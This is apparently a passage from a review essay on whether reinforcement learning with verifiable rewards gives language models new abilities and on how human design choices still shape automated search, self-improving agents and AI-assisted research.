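Training made the model almost three times as likely to succeed at the first attempt but reduced the total number of problems it could solve. The team saw similar reversals in code and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, a base model (before RLVR) solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

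Lucky guesses could distort this comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 attempts. Base models tend to give more varied answers, so they have more chances to guess correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

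Yue and colleagues call the inherited prior a "double-edged sword". AlphaZero could learn Go from scratch, but a language model has so many possible outputs that without a prior it would almost never get a reward. With a prior, it mostly explores answers close to what it already knows, because answers far from the prior are usually nonsense and get no reward.

They did find that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, raised the whole pass@k curve. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found a matching difference inside the networks. Distillation activated many new attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, while GRPO activated few and mainly reused existing pathways. But a distilled model gets past its starting point by relying on another model, much as Gödel Agent did when it sent questions to GPT-4o.

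### Solutions gained and lost

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL (2025), a method for much longer training. It penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model and periodically resets the reference, which helps keep the answers varied. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL paper reported solutions that sampling the base model could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled.

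Wu and colleagues tested ProRL by comparing it with its base model on each question, with the same number of attempts for both. The number ranged from 1,024 to 16,384, depending on the task. These are the counts for ProRL's second version:

| Which model solved the question | Maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only ProRL (gained) | 9 | 39 |
| Only the base model (lost) | 62 | 113 |
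| Neither | 127 | 666 |

ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed 175 that the base model solved. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Its designers' claim therefore seems to hold for some tasks but not for its abilities as a whole.

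Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses. Suppose two identical models each have a 1 in 256 chance of solving a question on each attempt. If each makes 256 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. Since chance produces gains and losses equally often, it can't explain a ratio of 175 to 48. It could explain some of the team's other results, such as one model's three gains and four losses, although all eight trained models lost more questions than they gained.

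The losses may come from how people run RLVR rather than from RLVR itself. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts (pass@256). More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

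They then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their training method gives wrong answers a negative reward even when every answer in the group is wrong, so it can push the model away from its usual mistakes without a correct answer to learn from. This is an important exception to the idea that RLVR only reinforces existing successes.

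During ordinary training, too, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models and one training set, so the balance of gains and losses could differ with other models or training data.

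*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. During training, the model may settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before it happens to write a correct solution.

### What successes and failures can prove

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. At the 95% confidence level, its success rate could be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. If the true rate is 0.1%, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one measure of what a base model can reach, not as a definition of it.

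Solving a new problem does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement in first-attempt scores into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer before the length limit, and "reliability" means being right more often among finished answers. "Reach" counts problems that the trained model solves but the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

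Reach contributed little, although the base model would still have a 66% chance of failing all eight tries at a problem it solves once in every 20 attempts. Letting the base model write longer answers closed most of the finishing gap. The team also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In a random sample, nine of ten new steps that a person had confirmed also appeared in the base model's attempts.

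*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model got 29 school maths problems wrong before RLVR and right immediately afterwards, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did seem to improve its reasoning modestly.

### When random rewards work

The starting model can influence the outcome more than the reward does. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

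Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the model. They show that clipping can favour behaviours that were already common, even when the rewards are meaningless. In this model, one such behaviour was reasoning by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often did not help Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

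Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when the Qwen model received the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that a mismatch in how the questions were presented probably made the model's initial score too low. But Chen argues in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) that random rewards can help even without memorisation. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and the question remains open.

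A more controlled experiment isolates the influence of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier one trained on 3.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a later one trained on a further 5 billion from the next phase of training. The team then trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

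These results are a reason to be cautious about the whole debate, because much of its evidence comes from Qwen models. An improvement in one model family may be better evidence of what that family had already learned than of the effects of RLVR.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They suggested that larger-scale training, or tasks in which a model acts repeatedly and receives the results, might produce new abilities. Experiments in 2026 tested both ideas.

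*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, the model's pass@1024 rose, meaning it solved problems that it had previously failed in all 1,024 attempts. Then pass@1024 levelled off while the first-attempt score kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* describes the first phase as unlocking abilities that were "dormant" in the base model, which is close to how Yue and colleagues would explain it. The experiment contradicts the claim that RLVR never increases the number of problems a model can solve, but the plateau suggests that this run had reached a limit.

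*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer expansion in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

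The idea about repeated action also has support from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), which studied models that take many actions in a row, for example in a game or a computer terminal. The trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several kinds of model, though most were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

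Yue and colleagues' main finding still holds for many single-answer maths problems, where RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Their broader result, that base models overtake trained ones given enough attempts, does not hold for every task. The difference may depend on how well the base model's training covered the task. Foundation models were probably trained on a lot of competition maths and much less material about formal specifications, so RLVR has more to add for formal specifications. ProRL partly fits this explanation because 39 of its 48 gains were outside maths, but so were most of its losses.

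### Reaching further in small steps

Getting better at each step can also let a model reach a solution that it would practically never have written before. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will then get the whole solution right about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, its success rate on the whole solution rises to about 12%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces apparently new abilities in this way. The model could already get every step right some of the time, so whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition of "new ability".

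Combining steps may be a skill that a model has to learn. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, g(f(ab)) is "baba". They first taught a model the individual functions by ordinary next-word training, then used RLVR on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations.

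Neither next-word training on the same data nor RLVR on single functions had these effects. Yuan and colleagues report that the single-function training improved only the individual skills. The choice of training problems therefore determined whether the model learned to combine what it knew.

Other studies also find that this choice matters, but disagree about what RLVR can add. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately usually failed problems that needed both, and they scored near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with two linked parts. The model reached 73.7% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 46.4% after training on ordinary problems.

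*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR helped with chains of three to five parts only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it knew the individual skills. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a model that has never linked two parts will rarely solve a chain of three or more, so it has almost no successes to reinforce.

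The most direct evidence that RLVR can pass a practical limit comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which used problems at five levels of difficulty. The base model solved nothing at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model solved such problems reliably within 16. The setting was artificial, and the base model might have solved a few with more attempts, but training still made a practically unavailable ability dependable.

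A self-improving agent can benefit from small steps even if its foundation model never changes. Suppose an improvement requires ten edits, and the model has a one in ten chance of proposing the right edit at each stage. Its chance of writing all ten in a single attempt is one in ten billion. If the agent instead tests each proposal and saves the correct edit before looking for the next, it needs about 100 attempts on average.

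This works only if the evaluator can detect that each edit is progress, or if the selection rule keeps versions whose value is not yet visible, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does. The model must also propose each edit within a reasonable number of attempts. If it would propose one of the ten edits only once in a billion attempts, the agent will almost certainly get stuck there unless it finds another route or a different model.

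## How far human design choices still decide the results

For about a decade, researchers have been handing design decisions over to automatic search. They began with board-game strategy and neural network architecture, and by 2026 they were trying it with whole research projects. People still made some of the decisions each time, so these experiments can show which human decisions affected the results.

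### What AlphaZero started with

In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. They wrote that it reached superhuman strength "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate), given only the rules of each game. It learned without human games, a library of openings or hand-written criteria for judging positions. In a later 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program that did use such criteria, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

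In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that AlphaZero had not started from a blank slate. AlphaZero chooses its moves by tree search, simulating promising sequences of moves and comparing where they lead. Its programmers wrote this search procedure instead of having the system learn it, and they drew on decades of work on game-playing programs. They also built convolution into its network, as designers of vision networks do.

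Silver and colleagues themselves listed further knowledge built into AlphaZero. The search used the exact rules to work out the position after each move it considered, and the network's output format reflected how the pieces move. The amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero's designers therefore gave it no human opinions about how to play chess well, but they still made several choices about how it would plan and learn.

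Some of the knowledge built into AlphaZero later proved unnecessary. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go using a model of each game that it had learned itself, though it still relied on built-in tree search.

### Drawing the space to search

Silver's team chose AlphaZero's network by hand. Neural architecture search automates that choice with a program that tries many designs, and Clune saw its early records on image benchmarks as a sign of what was coming. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar asked how much of this success was due to the search.

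The search space came from DARTS, a leading architecture-search method. In that space, an image network is a stack of copies of one small "cell". The search determines only how a few points in the cell connect and which of eight operations, such as a 3×3 convolution, goes on each connection. People chose those operations from ones that already worked well in hand-designed networks, and also decided how many cells to stack and how to train the resulting network.

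Li and Talwalkar then picked designs from this space at random, letting the candidates share weights to save computing time, and kept the one that did best in validation. The designs they found had an average error of 2.85% on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, compared with the 2.76% reported for DARTS. On a language benchmark, random search did slightly better than DARTS.

If one design in 20 in a search space is good enough, 60 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 0.006% if only one in a million is good enough. The people who defined the DARTS space had already excluded most of the bad designs, so the search method could add little. In 2020, *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, by Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci, compared eight search methods on five datasets. Many struggled to beat the average design in their own search space,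 and the recipe for training the final network strongly affected the reported scores.

### Starting from basic mathematics

Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google tried to remove most of that human knowledge in *AutoML-Zero*, also in 2020. Their system searches for whole learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. The programs are built from 65 operations from roughly school-level mathematics, such as adding two vectors or taking a sine. The team deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

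Almost every program in this space is useless, so random search performed far worse than the evolutionary search that the system used. Evolutionary search copies the best program from a small random sample of the population, changes the copy at random, adds it to the population and discards the oldest member.

An evolutionary search that started from empty programs rediscovered the two-layer neural network and the standard way of training it. On tasks that involved telling two CIFAR-10 image classes apart, the best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It used several techniques people had already invented, such as averaging a model's weights over the course of training. When data were scarce, the search also produced something resembling dropout, a common method that adds noise to stop a network memorising its examples.

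The team had not put any of these techniques into the operations, so in that respect the outcome didn't depend on what the designers knew, just as the hill-climbing program with a single peak ends up in the same place wherever it starts. But people had still supplied the three-part structure, the image tasks and the accuracy score. The wider space also made good results harder to reach. The search used a great deal of computing power to slightly outperform a simple network on small problems, while architecture search, with its narrower space, was competing with the best image networks of the time.

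### A learning rule that people did not write

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) reports the clearest case of search outperforming human design. The team searched for a learning rule, which determines how an agent changes after it sees the results of its actions. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its future reward and favour actions that turn out better than predicted.

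In this experiment, the agent's network produces a policy and some extra predictions that have no preset meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience and produces a target for the policy and for each prediction. The agent then adjusts its network to match these targets more closely, so the meta-network serves as the learning rule. The system trains the meta-network by tracing how its targets affected the reward that agents earned later, using many agents at once across 57 Atari games.

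On the Atari benchmark, agents that used the finished rule outperformed those that used published human-designed rules, including MuZero. The rule also did better than human-designed rules on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it, so it had not just adapted to Atari. When the team repeated the search with 103 environments instead of 57, the new rule did better than the first on several other unseen benchmarks.

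This goes beyond the recombination of known techniques that Gödel Agent and DGM-H achieved, because the discovered rule, not a human designer, determined what to predict. When Oh and colleagues analysed the extra predictions, they found that some anticipated important events, such as a large reward, in ways that standard predictions did not.

People still fixed the form of the rule, because the meta-network could only set targets and the agent always moved towards them in the same way. They also gave two of the agent's outputs conventional meanings, one being the value of each action. They trained the meta-network with an actor-critic method, a human-designed rule of the kind the search was meant to improve on, and did not replace it with the discovered rule. The gain from extra environments shows that the rule's quality also depended on which problems people chose for the search.

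### Choices hidden in the set-up

Few engineers can run a search on that scale. A more common approach is to have a foundation model rewrite an agent's code. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design. They suspect the difficulty lies in "hidden" choices that an engineer must make before such a rewriting loop can run but that research papers rarely discuss.

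They tested three of these choices separately:

| Hidden choice | Options | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the starting program | One function, or several separate ones | One function on one data-science task, several on the other |
| How much of each attempt the model sees before an update | A single step, or a longer stretch of play | Each option in four of eight Atari games |
| How many examples go into one update | One, three or five | One in three reasoning tasks, three in another three, five in two |

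These design choices could have substantial effects that are hard to predict. In a reasoning task about matching brackets, the final prompt was right 19% of the time when the model saw five examples per update and 18% when it saw one, but only 6% when it saw three. The evidence that the starting program matters is weaker. On the Spaceship Titanic task, the best of five runs that started with several functions beat 86.6% of the entries on a public leaderboard, and the best run that started with one function beat 72.7%. But average accuracy was practically the same, at 79.65% and 79.69%, so the gap comes from comparing the best runs on a leaderboard where scores are close together.

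Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 to do tasks in a computer terminal. Across 18 combinations, scores ranged from 33% to 80%. The best combination on this benchmark scored 27% on a second one, where a different combination led with 40%.

These ranges probably exaggerate the effects, because each score comes from only 15 tasks. If all 18 agents had the same 53% chance of succeeding at each task, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is more than the actual 11. The separate tests are therefore better evidence that hidden choices matter, and they also show that no single setting is best everywhere.

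Some of this guesswork may be avoidable. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an engineer who includes more tasks has to show less of each one. Nie and colleagues worked out a rule for this trade-off on the terminal tasks, based on the length of a task description relative to one step of work. They then applied it to DeepSWE, adjusting only for the length of its texts. At each of five budgets, the rule's choice scored within one percentage point of the best of the three options they had tried. The rule was less reliable when it was worked out on DeepSWE and applied to the terminal tasks. At one budget, its choice scored 44% when another option scored 63%.

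Nie and colleagues hope that research will eventually produce defaults that work for most agents, as it has for training neural networks. Engineers would then make fewer choices, but the defaults would be a prior that many systems shared. The team did not vary the source of feedback or the model that does the rewriting, which are two of the most disputed components.

### Whether the gains carry over

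If a system's improvement depends on its set-up, it may be useful only for the tasks people set. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *SelfImprove-Bench* to measure this. They had agents play six computer games, grouped by whether they mainly required planning, reasoning or exploration. Each agent could revise itself after every round of practice, and the team later tested it on tasks less and less like those it had practised.

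They compared the Hyperagents system with ACE, which keeps a growing list of advice for itself, and AHE, which rewrites its prompts, tools and harness. With three systems and six games, there were 18 cases at most levels. Counting any rise in score as an improvement, however small, their results come to this:

| Test | Cases that improved |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already practised on | 10 of 18 |
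| New tasks from the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main ability (Hyperagents system only) | 5 of 8 |

Self-improvement usually helped within the game that people had chosen for practice, but results on other games were mixed. All three systems got better at a minesweeper-like game after practising on another reasoning game, but practising on the minesweeper-like game made all three slightly worse at the other. Agents also did worse in eight of 18 cases when they returned to tasks they had seen before, so later revisions had sometimes undone earlier progress. Two of the games had only five fixed tasks each, and some of these changes are small enough to be noise.

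Xu and colleagues also broke the systems' final versions down into 915 separate revisions. Of these, 88% changed prompts and memory, and 12% changed the harness. None changed the improvement procedure, although the Hyperagents system had permission to edit it.

The team then applied the same mechanism to an existing agent, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly invited the system to revise its improvement procedure. Between 20% and 45% of the revisions it kept now changed that procedure, depending on the foundation model. The system used its ability to change a component only when people pointed it out. Similarly, in the selection-rule test in *Hyperagents*, the system rewrote the rule after researchers had made it editable.

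Making the improvement procedure editable brought a modest gain. In a fighting game, DeepSeek Harness scored 0.751 at first, 1.207 after revision with a fixed procedure, and 1.326 with an editable one. The fixed procedure therefore achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement. The choice of practice tasks had a larger effect in the same game. A Hyperagents system that practised on varied tasks of medium difficulty scored 1.433 on new ones, while one that repeated a single task scored 0.772. In another game, though, repeating one task gave a slightly higher score at medium difficulty, 0.100 compared with 0.085.

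### Choosing methods and choosing problems

In all these experiments, people chose the problem and gave the machine some freedom in how to solve it. AutoML-Zero could invent a way to classify images, and Oh and colleagues' system could find a better way to learn Atari games, but neither could switch to a different problem. R-Zero and Voyager picked their own tasks, but only within the domain their designers chose, which was maths for R-Zero and *Minecraft* for Voyager.

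AI research is a more demanding test, since deciding what is worth studying is part of the work. In the simplest tasks, an agent receives both the problem and the method. In CORE-Bench, for example, it gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

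According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's research, the company compared its models' suggestions for the next step in a project with what its researchers had chosen. The best model's suggestion was better than the researchers' choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models improved at choosing methods, but the researchers had already decided what each session was for. Choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end remain human strengths, according to the same summary.

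Agents have had more trouble taking a research question through to a finished paper. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two case studies in which they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves but settled early on one direction, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges' own answers to the same questions may have influenced what they expected. Still, the agents were free to change direction and made little use of that freedom, much as the Hyperagents system had left its improvement procedure unchanged.

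AI appears to be taking on more responsibility for research at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This category covers work that people still supervise, so Claude does not necessarily control the research it leads. Anthropic also used its own models for the rating, so an outside check would make the figure more convincing.

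*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a broader review published by the research organisation RAND in October 2026, found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and that several leading companies say AI generates most of their new code (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But it found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies may have systems that they have not described.

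METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks", meaning tasks for which somebody has already stated what counts as success. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR also cautioned that the benchmarks favour results that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement.

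METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

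Staff reported a much greater effect than the company's results show. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast but did not speed up the other half, such as deciding what to try and waiting for results, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast. This hypothetical example shows how a small number of remaining human decisions could still limit the overall speed.

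It is unclear how many of the ideas behind this progress came from AI. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted and were still unsure how to interpret it. There is little to compare it with from the wider industry, since Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models can be traced to ideas that AI proposed.
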